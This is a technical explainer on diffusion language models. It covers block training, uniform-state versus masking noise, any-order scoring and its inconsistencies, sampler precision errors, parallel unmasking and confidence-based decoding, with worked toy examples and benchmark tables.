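The block size therefore determines which conditionals the network learns. A twenty-token text has more than ten million conditionals under full masking, but only 160 with blocks of four (five blocks, each with 4 × 2³). A block model never learns to predict a token using tokens in later blocks. In the toy language, blocks of one word would train P(tea given hot) but not P(hot given tea). A result that depends on filling a gap from the text after it may carry over from LLaDA to a block model only if the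 gap and the relevant text are in the same block.

Many recent models use small blocks. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap* lists a block size of 4 for FLARE and the default SDAR (other SDAR releases use up to 64), 16 for Nemotron-TwoTower, and 32 for LLaDA2.0, Fast-dLLM v2 and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion. It also lists 32 for LLaDA and Dream, which, according to a footnote, use blocks only for generation.

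That footnote matters because summaries can hide the difference. The table in Kuleshov and colleagues lists a block size of 32 for the whole LLaDA family, although the original LLaDA trained on full sequences. It also lists 16 for the Nemotron diffusion models, which is right for Nemotron-TwoTower but not for Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, if the other list is correct. The safest source is the training section of the model's own report.

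The cost of training is another reason to expect small blocks. Earlier work had found that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much training compute as a left-to-right model to reach the same likelihood. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap* trained about 1,700 models and, using a more exact measure of likelihood, put the multiple at 12.8 for full-sequence masking. With block training and an encoder-decoder architecture, it fell to 7.8 for blocks of 32, 4.6 for blocks of 8 and 3.0 for blocks of 4. All the runs used a single random seed, but the trend is large and consistent. The diffusion models that need the least compute are thus the ones with the least any-order training.

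The proof as stated doesn't cover designs without fixed token positions, because it assigns every token a position before masking starts. Edit Flows and FlexMDM, two such methods in the survey by Kuleshov and colleagues, can change the text's length during generation through operations such as insertion and deletion.

### DiffusionGemma and uniform-state noise

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, fails the first question. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the conversion of Gemma 4, a left-to-right model with 25.2 billion parameters, into one that generates 256 tokens at a time. Each block, or "canvas", starts as random tokens from the vocabulary. The network revises the canvas repeatedly until it is finished, after which its tokens are permanent and the next canvas begins.

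Between canvases, this is the ordinary left-to-right chain rule. Inside a canvas, the noise is uniform-state, so nothing marks which visible tokens are genuine.

Theorem 1 needs such a mark because its proof counts only the complete texts that agree with the visible tokens. Under uniform noise, texts that disagree with those tokens also count, and some texts are more likely than others to turn into the noisy text.

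To see this in the toy language, suppose the noise replaces each word with probability 0.4, drawing the replacement at random from the two words possible in that position. Half of the replacements leave the word as it was, so each word reads the same as before with probability 0.8. Now suppose the network sees "cold tea":

| Clean text | Its probability | Probability of becoming "cold tea" | Product |
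|---|---|---|---|
| cold tea | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.064 |
| hot tea | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.064 |
| cold juice | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.064 |
| hot juice | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.004 |
| **Total** | | | **0.196** |

The clean text is "cold tea" with probability 0.064/0.196, or about 0.33. Under masking, two visible words would settle the matter.

The prediction also depends on the noise level, and this dependence cannot be factored out. Given only the visible "tea", the probability that the first word was "hot" is 0.68 at this noise level and 0.56 when the noise replaces words with probability 0.8. The clean-data conditional is 0.8 in both cases. The number of masks reveals the noise level of a masked text, but as *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) notes, the level is not observable under uniform or Gaussian noise.

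The choice of loss also matters more for uniform-state models. *Uniform Diffusion Models Revisited* (Gourevitch, Janati and colleagues, 2026) shows that two common training objectives for these models have different optimal predictions. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the network to predict the probability of the clean word given everything visible, including the word now in that position, which is 0.35 for "hot" in the example. A standard form of the ELBO trains it to predict a "leave-one-out" probability, which ignores the word in that position and is 0.68 for "hot". At a masked position the two probabilities are the same, because a mask contains no evidence about the word beneath it.

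Gourevitch and colleagues prove that if the network knows which positions the noise has reached, the uniform-state prediction problem becomes exactly the masked one. In the example, if we know that "cold" is noise and "tea" is not, the probability of "hot" is 0.8 again. Knowing only which random word the noise would put in each position isn't enough, because the original text might already contain that word there.

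DiffusionGemma uses cross-entropy over all positions in the canvas, with no weighting by noise level. This loss doesn't bound the probability of a text. In the toy language with two words per position, a network that looked only at a word's own noisy version could reach an average of 0.5 nats per word, or 1.0 for the text. A perfect network would do at least as well. But the average negative log probability under the true distribution is 1.19 nats, and no model can average less, so an upper bound on a model's negative log probability can't average 1.0.

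The answers to the fourth and fifth questions are further evidence that the result doesn't cover DiffusionGemma. At every step, its sampler accepts the predictions with the least uncertainty and fills all other positions with new random tokens, including positions where it had previously accepted a token. The network also receives a self-conditioning signal computed from its previous probabilities for every position. Under uniform noise, this signal can contain information that the current tokens don't, because the sampler may since have discarded the tokens that produced it.

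Google DeepMind calls the process "roughly any-order autoregressive" in one setting, where a version of the model from before reinforcement learning takes 192 steps per canvas. That is about 1.3 tokens per step, so the description is reasonable for the pace of generation. But that pace doesn't make the visible tokens certain or the loss equal to the any-order loss. The released model averages about 12 steps per canvas, which is much further from one token per step.

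DiffusionGemma's weights can also generate text left to right with causal attention when loaded back into the Gemma 4 architecture. In that mode, the reading-order chain rule gives exact probabilities. Anyone reporting a finding about DiffusionGemma therefore needs to state which mode it concerns.

### Mercury

Mercury is a family of commercial diffusion models from the startup Inception. *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the first models as transformers trained to predict several tokens in parallel, which is true of nearly every diffusion language model. *Text Generation by Diffusion*, an early report on Mercury Coder, noted that the company had shared little about the model or its training methods.

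The launch of Mercury 2 didn't establish which type of noise the model uses. Inception explained that the model starts with "a rough sketch of the full output" and refines it by denoising, but a rough sketch could consist of masks, random tokens or noisy vectors. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* adds that the model refines several text blocks simultaneously, which doesn't identify the noise type either.

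Kuleshov, a senior author of the 2025 Mercury report, also co-wrote a survey that lists Mercury 2 as a commercial release. However, the survey's comparison of noise types covers only three open-weight families, not Mercury 2.

Inception has since released two more versions. IlSoftware.it's *Il modello AI Mercury 2.5 oltre ogni limite* describes Mercury 2.5 as starting from an incomplete or noisy sequence, which again fits either kind of noise. iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3* reports that Mercury 3 forms and refines several tokens in parallel, but does not specify the noise process. Unless Inception publishes the noise process, there is no basis for saying whether the theorem applies to any Mercury model.

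### How much current use the result covers

The models the result most clearly covers are research releases of about 8 billion parameters, which aren't necessarily weak. Nie, Min and colleagues report an average of 63.9 on eight benchmarks for iLLaDA's base version, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 leads by 77.1 to 67.1 on a different set of benchmarks.

Most of the fastest diffusion language models fall outside the result. In Google DeepMind's comparison, DiffusionGemma generates 1,479 tokens per second and Mercury 2 generates 600, while LLaDA 2.1 Flash, a masked model with 100 billion parameters, generates 375. The hardware differs, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Mercury 2 scores 79.4, DiffusionGemma 69.1 and LLaDA 2.1 Flash 39.4. But on the AIME mathematics competition, LLaDA 2.1 Flash scores 80.0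 and DiffusionGemma 69.1.

The verdicts below concern the training loss. "Covered within blocks" assumes that the model uses the standard masking rates and weights inside each block.

| Model | Noise type | Block structure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masking | Full sequence in training, blocks in generation | Covered |
| iLLaDA 8B | Masking | Full sequence in training, blocks in generation | Covered |
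| Dream 7B | Masking | Full sequence in training, optional blocks in generation | Covered if the loss weight is 1/t; otherwise only the ideal predictions match |
| DiffuLLaMA | Masking | Full sequence | Same condition as Dream |
| LLaDA2.0, Fast-dLLM v2, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion | Masking | Blocks of 32 | Covered within blocks |
| Nemotron-TwoTower | Masking | Blocks of 16 | Covered within blocks |
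| SDAR, FLARE | Masking | Blocks of 4 (SDAR also up to 64) | Covered within blocks, and close to left-to-right at size 4 |
| DiffusionGemma | Random tokens | Blocks of 256 | Not covered |
| Mercury 2, 2.5 and 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed in detail | Undetermined |

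## Scoring text and testing whether the orders agree

For a model that the equality covers, the training loss also serves as a score for any finished text. The score is an average over orders, and a long text has too many orders to compute it exactly, but random masks give a good estimate. Interpreting the estimate is harder, because measurements show that real models give the same text different probabilities in different orders.

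### Estimating the score

The method that needs the least compute reuses the training procedure that draws the number of masks uniformly from 1 to L and multiplies the average loss at the masked positions by L. A text's score is the average of the results over many draws. The standard error of that score is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of draws.

We score an answer to a prompt by keeping the prompt visible throughout and letting L be the number of tokens in the answer. Drawing a masking rate instead also works, but the estimates vary much more, as we saw with "hot tea".

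The other method reveals the text one token at a time in a random order, adds up the L losses, and averages the totals over several orders. This is much slower for a network with bidirectional attention, which needs a separate run for each token, as *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* points out. But unlike the first method, it gives a separate score for each order.

### Two orders, two probabilities

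Suppose a network has learned the toy language perfectly except that it gives "hot" a probability of 0.4 before "tea", when the right value is 0.8. In reading order, "hot tea" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. In reverse order, it has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The mistake also affects "cold tea":

| Text | Reading order | Reverse order | Mixture of both orders | Exponential of minus the average loss |
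|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot tea | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.283 |
| hot juice | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| cold tea | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.173 |
| cold juice | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **0.956** |

The probability of "hot tea" depends on the order in which the model generates text. It is 0.40 if the sampler always writes in reading order, 0.20 if it always writes in reverse, and 0.30 (a negative log-probability of 1.204 nats) if it picks one of the two orders at random. Each of these methods gives a proper distribution, because the probabilities of the four texts add up to one. Taguchi (2026) points out in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* that any fixed order defines a proper distribution, even if the network's predictions contradict each other. He checked his code on a system small enough to list all 4,096 sequences, and the probabilities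 summed to one, up to rounding error, for both a consistent and an inconsistent set of predictions.

The average loss is (0.916 + 1.609)/2 = 1.263 nats, which is 0.059 above the mixture's 1.204. It corresponds to a value of 0.283, which isn't the probability of "hot tea" under any sampler. The values in the last column are lower bounds on the mixture's probabilities, and they add up to only 0.956, so they aren't a distribution. *DUEL* (2026) also distinguishes, for samplers in general, between the distribution a model generates from, which is determined by the rule for choosing positions, and the training loss, which is the average over uniformly random orders.

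The gap of 0.059 is easy to compute because there are only two orders. For a text of L tokens, the mixture sums over about L! orders, which *See Every Block Once* (2026) calls computationally prohibitive. We could instead draw a few orders, average their probabilities and take the logarithm. On average this gives a tighter bound than the average loss, and drawing more orders tightens it further, but only slowly for long texts. If two orders differ by only 0.1 nats per token on a 128-token text, one gives the text about 360,000 times the probability of the other. A few favourable orders therefore dominate the average, and a small sample is likely to miss them.

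### Two kinds of spread

A reported score should come with two measures of spread, because the standard error alone doesn't show whether the orders agree. A perfect network's estimates for "hot tea", 1.386 and 0.446, have a standard deviation of 0.47 nats, even though both orders give the same probability. The faulty network's estimates are 1.386 half the time, and 0.446 and 1.833 a quarter of the time each, with a standard deviation of 0.51, which is almost the same. Most of the variation arises because some masked words are harder to predict than others.

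Scoring in complete orders distinguishes the two networks. The perfect network's loss is 0.916 in both orders, so the standard deviation is zero. The faulty network's losses are 0.916 and 1.609, with a standard deviation of 0.35. More draws shrink the standard error of the average towards zero, but the disagreement between orders remains because it is a property of the network.

In practice, one estimates a text's score using many draws of the number of masks, then scores the text in a few complete orders, including reading order and its reverse, and reports how much those scores differ per token.

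### Why the conditionals can conflict

A left-to-right model can't have this problem. Young, Chen and You (2023) explain why in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* by counting free numbers. With V possible tokens and a text of length L, a joint distribution has V^L probabilities that must add up to one, so V^L − 1 of them are free. A left-to-right model's predictions also contain exactly V^L − 1 free numbers, and any setting of them, even in an untrained network, defines one joint distribution.

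A masked model has more free numbers than the joint distribution. Its predictions of one token from all the others already have L × (V^L − V^(L−1)). In the toy language, the joint distribution has three free numbers, and so do the reading-order factors: P(hot), P(tea given hot) and P(tea given cold). The full set of masked predictions has six, because it adds P(tea), P(hot given tea) and P(hot given juice). The three reading-order factors fix the joint distribution and therefore the correct values of the other three, but the network outputs all six separately.

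*CONTESTS* (2024) gives an extreme example with two words. If a network gives the second word a probability of 0.9, and the first word 0.9 given the second, the pair has probability 0.81. Starting with the first word, the same network could give it 0.1, and the second word 0.1 given the first, so the pair would have probability 0.01. Each prediction is valid on its own. The training loss pushes each prediction towards its true value, and so towards agreement, but it has no term that compares them.

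Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2022), in *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way*, treat this redundancy as a waste of training. They train on a smaller set of conditionals that is still enough to compute the probability of any part of the data given any other part, and they give more weight to the conditionals that the model will use most. In the toy language, for instance, one could drop P(hot given tea) and recover it by Bayes' rule. Their method improved likelihoods on text, images and tabular data. However, a model trained this way no longer has the uniform any-order loss, so the equality with the standard diffusion loss doesn't apply.

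### Evidence from BERT and its relatives

The first measurements came from masked language models that were not designed to generate text. For two positions with two candidate words each, Young and colleagues use an identity that any joint distribution must satisfy. With the toy words, it reads

$$\frac{P(\text{tea} \mid \text{hot})}{P(\text{juice} \mid \text{hot})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{hot} \mid \text{juice})}{P(\text{cold} \mid \text{juice})} = \frac{P(\text{hot} \mid \text{tea})}{P(\text{cold} \mid \text{tea})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{tea} \mid \text{cold})}{P(\text{juice} \mid \text{cold})}.$$

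For the perfect network, both sides equal 1. For the faulty one, the right side is (0.4/0.6) × (0.2/0.8), or one sixth. Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", each in the same sentence. They solved the identity for one conditional and compared the result with RoBERTa's own prediction. The log probabilities differed on average by 0.836 for the base model and 0.792 for the large one, or a factor of a little over two in probability. They call their method of choosing the pairs "somewhat unprincipled", so the exact size of the gap may depend on that method.

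They also found that the conflicts can change answers. They gave UL2, a masked model with 20 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark in several formats. One format masked only the answer. Others also masked some of the question but supplied those tokens to the part of the network that writes the output, so UL2 always had the same information. On average, two formats led to different answers 14% of the time. UL2 fills in whole spans of text with a separate decoder, so this figure doesn't transfer directly to masked diffusion models.

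In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) asked how far BERT's predictions are from those of any joint distribution. They masked two tokens in a sentence and used a classical theorem to rebuild the pair's joint distribution from BERT's predictions of each token given the other. If those predictions are compatible, the rebuilt distribution reproduces them exactly. With BERT-base and adjacent tokens from SNLI, a dataset of short sentences, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between BERT's predictions and those of the rebuilt distribution was 2.10, rather than zero. This average includes every word in the vocabulary as the other token, even words that make no sense in context. When the other token was the actual word from the sentence, the divergence was 0.42, so the predictions are still incompatible in ordinary contexts but conflict much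 less.

The same study looked for the joint distribution whose conditionals come closest to BERT's. On random pairs from SNLI, this distribution predicted single words slightly better than BERT-base, with a perplexity of 10.76 compared with 11.22. On XSUM, a summarisation dataset, it did slightly worse, at 5.00 compared with 4.88. At least some of the conflict between BERT's conditionals is therefore error that requiring consistency would remove. But each example took over 28,000 runs of the network for two tokens, which makes this repair impractical for whole texts.

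BERT is also an unfair test of any-order training because a chain-rule score starts with every token masked, which almost never happens in BERT's training.

### Measurements on masked diffusion models

In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Yao (2026) ran the test on LLaDA-2.1-mini, a later member of the LLaDA family that works in blocks of 32 tokens. For each of 1,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, Yao gave the model the first 32 tokens and scored the next 128 one at a time, in several orders.

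The same network gave the same text an average of −3.00 nats per token in reading order and −3.49 in the worst order, which correspond to perplexities of about 20 and 33. The network's predictions therefore don't come from a single joint distribution.

Two random orders would typically differ by less than 0.49 nats. Yao's worst order picks out the network's errors by always revealing the true token to which the network currently gives the lowest probability, which requires knowing the text in advance. However, the experiment changed the order only within blocks, which always ran from left to right, so it didn't test orders that jump across the whole text.

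Two orders can give similar totals but differ at individual steps. Revealing the most confidently predicted true token first gave almost the same total as reading order, but the variance of the log probability across steps differed by about a factor of two. Yao recommends reporting this variance along with the mean, since one very uncertain step can derail generation.

Taguchi tested BERT-base and the original LLaDA 8B. He scored each text from left to right and from right to left, and divided the difference in log probability by the number of tokens. He concluded that this number can't measure a property of the text itself, such as whether its sentences describe causes followed by effects, because it would be zero for every text if the network's predictions were consistent. Any nonzero value comes from the network's inconsistency, though some texts may expose more of it than others.

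The measurements fit this argument. Taguchi computed the number for every arrangement of a text's four sentences and ranked the original among them, on a scale with 48 steps. On the same texts, the original came 13 steps below the middle for one model and one step above it for the other. A real property of the texts should have shifted both in the same direction. Anyone who finds that a masked model scores some kind of text better in one direction should therefore repeat the test with a second model before drawing conclusions about the text.

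Scoring a text in reverse order means predicting the last token first while keeping every token in its place. This is easily confused with scoring a reversed text, where moving the tokens produces gibberish. When Taguchi reversed the tokens of ordinary passages and scored them with GPT-2, an early left-to-right model, the log probability fell by about 3 nats per token, mostly because the grammar was gone. A standard left-to-right model can score a reversed text but can't score a text in reverse order.

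### The ensemble interpretation

Ou and colleagues acknowledge that the orders will generally disagree. They say the model can be seen as an ensemble of autoregressive models, one per order, and is "potentially more robust" than a model with a fixed order.

This accurately describes a random-order sampler. The mixture is also guaranteed to have a lower loss than its members have on average. Averaged over texts from the toy language, the faulty network's loss is 1.193 nats in reading order, the lowest possible, and 1.361 in reverse. The mean of the two is 1.277, while the mixture's loss is 1.239.

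But the mixture still does worse than reading order alone. An ensemble protects against relying on a bad order, but if we already know which order is good, using it alone works better. Robustness in the everyday sense would also require the ensemble's members to make different mistakes, and they all share one set of parameters. There is some indirect evidence that they differ usefully, since accuracy often improved when Young and colleagues took the most confident answer across up to ten masking formats. Ou and colleagues didn't test the robustness claim themselves, and it doesn't apply to a single generated text, which comes from only one order.

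The interpretation also does not determine which score to report. The average loss is a valid bound for predicting how often a random-order sampler writes a given text. The reading-order score is exact and refers to the same kind of distribution as a left-to-right model's score, which makes it useful for comparing the two models, but it describes a sampler that users may never run.

### Why reading order usually scores better

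No order has an advantage in principle. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* states that, by the chain rule, the lowest achievable loss equals the entropy of the data in every order. The loss at individual steps can still differ. In the version of the toy language where "cold tea" has probability 0.3 and "cold juice" 0.2, the lowest average loss in reading order is 0.693 nats for the first word and 0.587 for the second. In reverse order, it is 0.611 for the first prediction and 0.669 for the second. Both orders total 1.280 nats.

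A model's average loss is the entropy of the text plus the total error of its predictions. The entropy is the same in every order, so if one order has a lower average loss over many texts, the network's predictions along that order contain less total error. This doesn't hold for a single text, because an inaccurate network can give that text too much probability.

Experiments in the same paper show that reading order is easier to learn. They used GPT-2-sized networks with causal attention and varied only the order of the tokens:

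- A network trained on random orders (Finding 1) improved much more slowly at first than one trained in reading order.
- A network trained on one fixed random order (Finding 2) was also much slower than one trained in reading order. Shuffling the tokens only within small blocks, while keeping the blocks in reading order, gave a speed in between.
- When 10% of the training examples used reading order and the rest used random orders (Finding 3), the reading-order loss fell faster and ended lower. The loss on random orders improved too.

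The second result is the most informative because each network had only one order to learn. The difficulty of learning many orders at once could explain the first result but not this one, so something about the order itself must matter. The likely reason is that the words just before a gap predict what fills it better than words scattered across the text do.

The benefit to random orders in the third result is less certain. When the researchers increased the proportion of reading-order examples, the reading-order loss fell but the any-order loss rose. Their final model does much better than σ-GPT, an earlier any-order model, with a reading-order perplexity of 30.86 on WikiText-103 compared with 43.68. But the final model also differs in how the network receives the position of the next token and in its use of averaged weights, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the 10% of reading-order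 examples. None of the models had more than about 350 million parameters.

The paper also reports scores for the two masked diffusion models from the earlier comparison, SEDD and RADD, in both reading order and the average over orders. These are perplexities for the medium-sized models, so lower is better:

| Model and order | LAMBADA | WikiText2 | Penn Treebank | WikiText-103 | One Billion Words |
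|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDD, reading order | 39.19 | 30.29 | 88.18 | 30.05 | 53.54 |
| SEDD, any order | 42.77 | 31.04 | 87.12 | 29.98 | 61.19 |
| RADD, reading order | 38.60 | 29.71 | 76.00 | 29.96 | 52.36 |
| RADD, any order | 41.96 | 29.96 | 79.06 | 28.51 | 57.07 |
| GPT-2, reading order | 35.66 | 31.80 | 123.14 | 31.39 | 55.72 |

SEDD and RADD trained on all orders equally, yet reading order scores better in seven of the ten comparisons. The largest difference is 0.13 nats per token, for SEDD on One Billion Words. Reading order is worse by 0.05 nats for RADD on WikiText-103, and the other exceptions are small. The any-order figures are identical to those Ou and colleagues had already published, so the two sets of scores may come from different evaluation runs, and I would give little weight to the smaller differences.

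These differences are well below Yao's 0.49 nats, as we should expect. Each is the gap between the reading-order score and an average over orders, and it is also averaged over texts, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel. But the differences still affect comparisons with left-to-right models. On One Billion Words, RADD does worse than GPT-2 by the any-order score and better by the reading-order score. GPT-2 was trained on different data, so neither result shows which approach is better.

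### Completing poems forwards and backwards

Nie, Zhu and colleagues tested direction differently in the LLaDA paper. They collected 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems and asked models for the line before or after a given one, with no extra training for the task. Left-to-right models are known to do badly at giving the preceding line, a weakness called the reversal curse.

GPT-4o, a much larger left-to-right model, got about 83% right going forwards and 34% going backwards. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 76% to 38%. LLaDA 8B got about half right going forwards and about six percentage points less going backwards.

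We would expect this from any-order training. A left-to-right model learns to produce the second line from the first, while LLaDA has also learned to produce the first from the second. But LLaDA's small drop partly reflects its weak forward score, which was far below the other two models'. Its backward score was the highest of the three, but only a few points above Qwen2.5's. With 496 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points. The models also differ in size and training data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of training order.

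Similar accuracy in both directions doesn't show that the orders agree, because the test counts correct answers and doesn't compare probabilities. To check agreement on the same poems, one would mask both lines and score the pair twice, revealing the first line first in one run and the second line first in the other. A consistent model would give the same total score both times, however well it had learned the poem.

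## Following the sampler: order and parallel steps

The any-order loss describes a sampler that reveals one token at a time, picks each position at random and never changes a revealed token. A masked diffusion model can generate text this way, but most models in use don't. They fill several positions per step, choose positions by the network's confidence, or mask revealed tokens again and replace them. These choices can change the distribution of the generated text even though the network and its training loss stay the same.

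### The first-hitting sampler

The standard sampler divides the time from 1 to 0 into N steps and, at each step, gives every mask the same chance of turning into a token. When there are many more steps than tokens, most steps change nothing, but the sampler still draws random numbers for every mask and every vocabulary entry. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with the first-hitting sampler, which jumps from one change to the next.

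This works because the network has no influence on when a mask disappears. The noise schedule determines the timing, and the network determines only which token appears. Let λ be the masking probability at the current time, and suppose n masks remain. On the scale of λ, the masking times of these n tokens are independent and uniform between 0 and λ. Generation runs backwards, so the next mask to disappear is the one with the largest masking time. That time lies below x with probability (x/λ)ⁿ. Setting this probability equal to a uniform random number u and solving for x gives the next time:

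$$\lambda_{\text{next}} = \lambda\, u^{1/n}$$

The sampler draws u, moves to the new time, picks one of the n masks with equal probability and fills it from the network's prediction. It repeats this until no masks remain. In the toy language, the first word appears at λ = 2/3 on average and the second at λ = 1/3.

This sampler is exact, so its output has the same distribution as that of the standard sampler with infinitely many steps. If the network has no time input, the times don't affect the text and the sampler can skip them. It then just picks a random masked position, fills it, and repeats, which is how an any-order autoregressive model generates text. The two kinds of model are therefore equivalent in generation as well as in training.

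Zheng and colleagues measured speedups of up to 20 times, though they note that the gain depends on the setup. An earlier method reused the network's last output whenever a step changed nothing. For a single text, this limits the number of network runs to the number of tokens. But in a batch of B texts of length L, it skips a run only when no text changed, and the number of runs approaches B × L as the steps become finer. The first-hitting sampler gives each text in the batch its own unmasking times.

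### The 32-bit sampling error

Before this work, several papers had reported that masked diffusion models could beat comparable left-to-right models on generative perplexity, given enough sampling steps. Generative perplexity is the perplexity of the generated text under a separate language model. Lower is better, and repetitive text scores low because repeated words are easy to predict. Zheng and colleagues found that SEDD's score fell below 15 with about 50,000 steps, but the text had degenerated into strings such as "lane lane lane lane".

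They traced the problem to the code that draws random tokens. For each option, the code adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the log of the option's probability, then picks the option with the highest total. The noise is −log(−log u) for a uniform random number u, and in exact arithmetic it has no upper limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, u can be at most 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which caps the noise at about 16.6, so very improbable options are picked less often than they should be.

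Options become that improbable because "stay masked" is also an option at every step. With 2,048 equal steps, a mask has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming a token in the first step. If the network gives a particular token a probability of 1 in 8,192, that token's chance in this step is 2⁻²⁴, which the cap reduces to about 37% of the correct value. A token ten times less likely almost never appears. Using more steps makes this worse, although in theory it should make sampling more accurate.

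To confirm the cause, Zheng and colleagues switched to 64-bit arithmetic and then put the 32-bit cap back by hand:

| Sampling code | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit cap | 28.64 | 5.12 |

Entropy here measures the variety of tokens in a text. Each row is based on only eight samples, but the differences are large, and the third row leaves little doubt that the cap caused them. The cap has an effect similar to lowering the temperature, which makes a sampler favour probable tokens more strongly. It also changes the order in which positions are filled, because it reduces the chance of being filled more for positions with many improbable candidates than for positions with one strong candidate.

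With the error corrected, the masked diffusion models had a generative perplexity of around 100, while a left-to-right model with the same architecture and training setup stayed below 40. Earlier claims that masked diffusion does better on this metric are therefore unreliable unless accompanied by the numerical precision and the entropy. The first-hitting sampler largely avoids the problem even in 32-bit arithmetic, because leaving a token masked is not one of the outcomes it samples from.

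### Filling several tokens at once

Generating one token per network run gives up the speed that makes diffusion models attractive. Parallel unmasking fills several positions from a single run and draws each token independently of the others.

Suppose a perfect network fills both words of the toy language in one step. It gives each word a probability of 0.5, so all four texts have probability 0.25. The two rare texts, "hot juice" and "cold tea", should appear with a combined probability of 0.2 but now appear with probability 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to this one is

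$$0.8 \log\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.1}{0.25} = 0.193 \text{ nats},$$

which is the mutual information between the two words. More training can't reduce it because the network's predictions are already correct.

If a sentence can begin with "They sell" or "She sells", a sampler that fills both positions at once may write "She sell" (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025, *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*).

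More steps reduce the problem. With ten equal steps, the two toy words share a step one time in ten, and the rare texts appear with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. For any group of tokens Y that a sampler fills together, given the visible text X, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, state the minimum divergence as

$$C(Y \mid X) = \sum_i H(y_i \mid X) - H(Y \mid X),$$

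where H is entropy. The value is zero when the tokens don't depend on each other given X. It is also close to zero when each token is nearly certain.

Real samplers unmask predictable tokens in parallel. Zhong and colleagues recorded which tokens LLaDA2-flash, a 100-billion-parameter masked model, most often filled together. They were mainly newlines, punctuation, JSON delimiters, mathematical symbols and stock transition phrases. The context largely determines these tokens, so unmasking them in parallel introduces very little error.

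The same study compared eight masked diffusion models with left-to-right models on 58 benchmarks and found that the diffusion models still trailed left-to-right models of similar size. The diffusion models that came closest used small blocks. One of them, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, used blocks of four tokens and filled only one token per step. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to parallel unmasking.

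The benchmark results don't establish that explanation. The minimum loss applies only to tokens filled in the same step, so a model that fills a block of 32 one token at a time avoids it. Smaller blocks also bring training closer to reading order, which is easier to learn. Either effect could account for the better scores. Varying only the number of tokens per step in a single network would separate the two effects.

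Zhong and colleagues also found that LLaDA2-flash filled more tokens per step in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. A sampler that fills more positions when the network is confident will go faster on easy questions, which the network is also more likely to get right. The finding therefore doesn't mean that parallel unmasking improves accuracy.

### Choosing positions by confidence

A sampler that fills one token at a time still departs from the any-order model if it chooses positions based on the network's predictions. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* that choosing positions this way helps because any-order training includes prediction problems that no practical network can solve.

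They prove this for data with two kinds of token, where some are random and the rest are computed from them. For example, the random tokens could be the colours of points in a graph, and each computed token could record whether two points have different colours. It is easy to write the colours first and then the comparisons. But if the colours are hidden and some comparisons are visible, the network has to find a colouring that satisfies them. Assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, there is a range of masking rates where, in a substantial share of cases, no efficient algorithm can recover the hidden colours. Any-order training includes these cases, while training in the right order avoids them.

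The imbalance is milder in text. Kim and colleagues measured one masked diffusion model's validation loss as 3.171 in reading order, 3.212 in orders fairly close to it, and 3.245 in random orders.

If the conditionals were exact, the order wouldn't matter, but a real network predicts some tokens less accurately than others, so a sampler may do better by avoiding the hard ones. Kim and colleagues tested two rules for choosing the next position. One picks the position whose most probable token has the highest probability, and the other picks the one with the largest gap in probability between its two most probable tokens.

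The two rules differ when the top two tokens at a position are almost equally likely. Suppose these tokens have probabilities 0.48 and 0.47 at one position, and 0.45 and 0.10 at another. The first rule picks the first position, while the margin rule picks the second, where the margin is 0.35 instead of 0.01.

This situation is common in Sudoku, where an empty cell often has two plausible digits. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

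| Method | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, random order | 6.88 | 3.62 | 76.9 |
| Masked diffusion, highest probability | 18.51 | 9.44 | 98.5 |
| Masked diffusion, largest margin | 89.49 | 49.88 | 98.3 |
| Left-to-right model, no order information | 9.73 | not reported | 80.31 |
| Left-to-right model, trained with a solving order | 87.18 | 32.57 | 91.17 |

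In a Zebra puzzle, the solver works out from a list of clues which attributes belong together. The masked diffusion models had 6 million parameters for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra puzzles, compared with 42 million for the left-to-right models. The harder Sudoku puzzles required either trial and error or strategies that never appeared in training.

The jump from 6.88% to 89.49% required no further training, so the network already had most of the information it needed. But the margin rule's large advantage over the simpler rule may be specific to these puzzles. That advantage disappears on Zebra puzzles. Kim and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a network of the same size solved every Sudoku with the simpler rule, though apparently on an easier set.

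Puzzles are also a special case because each has one correct answer. The sampler only has to find that answer, not reproduce a distribution over many possible texts.

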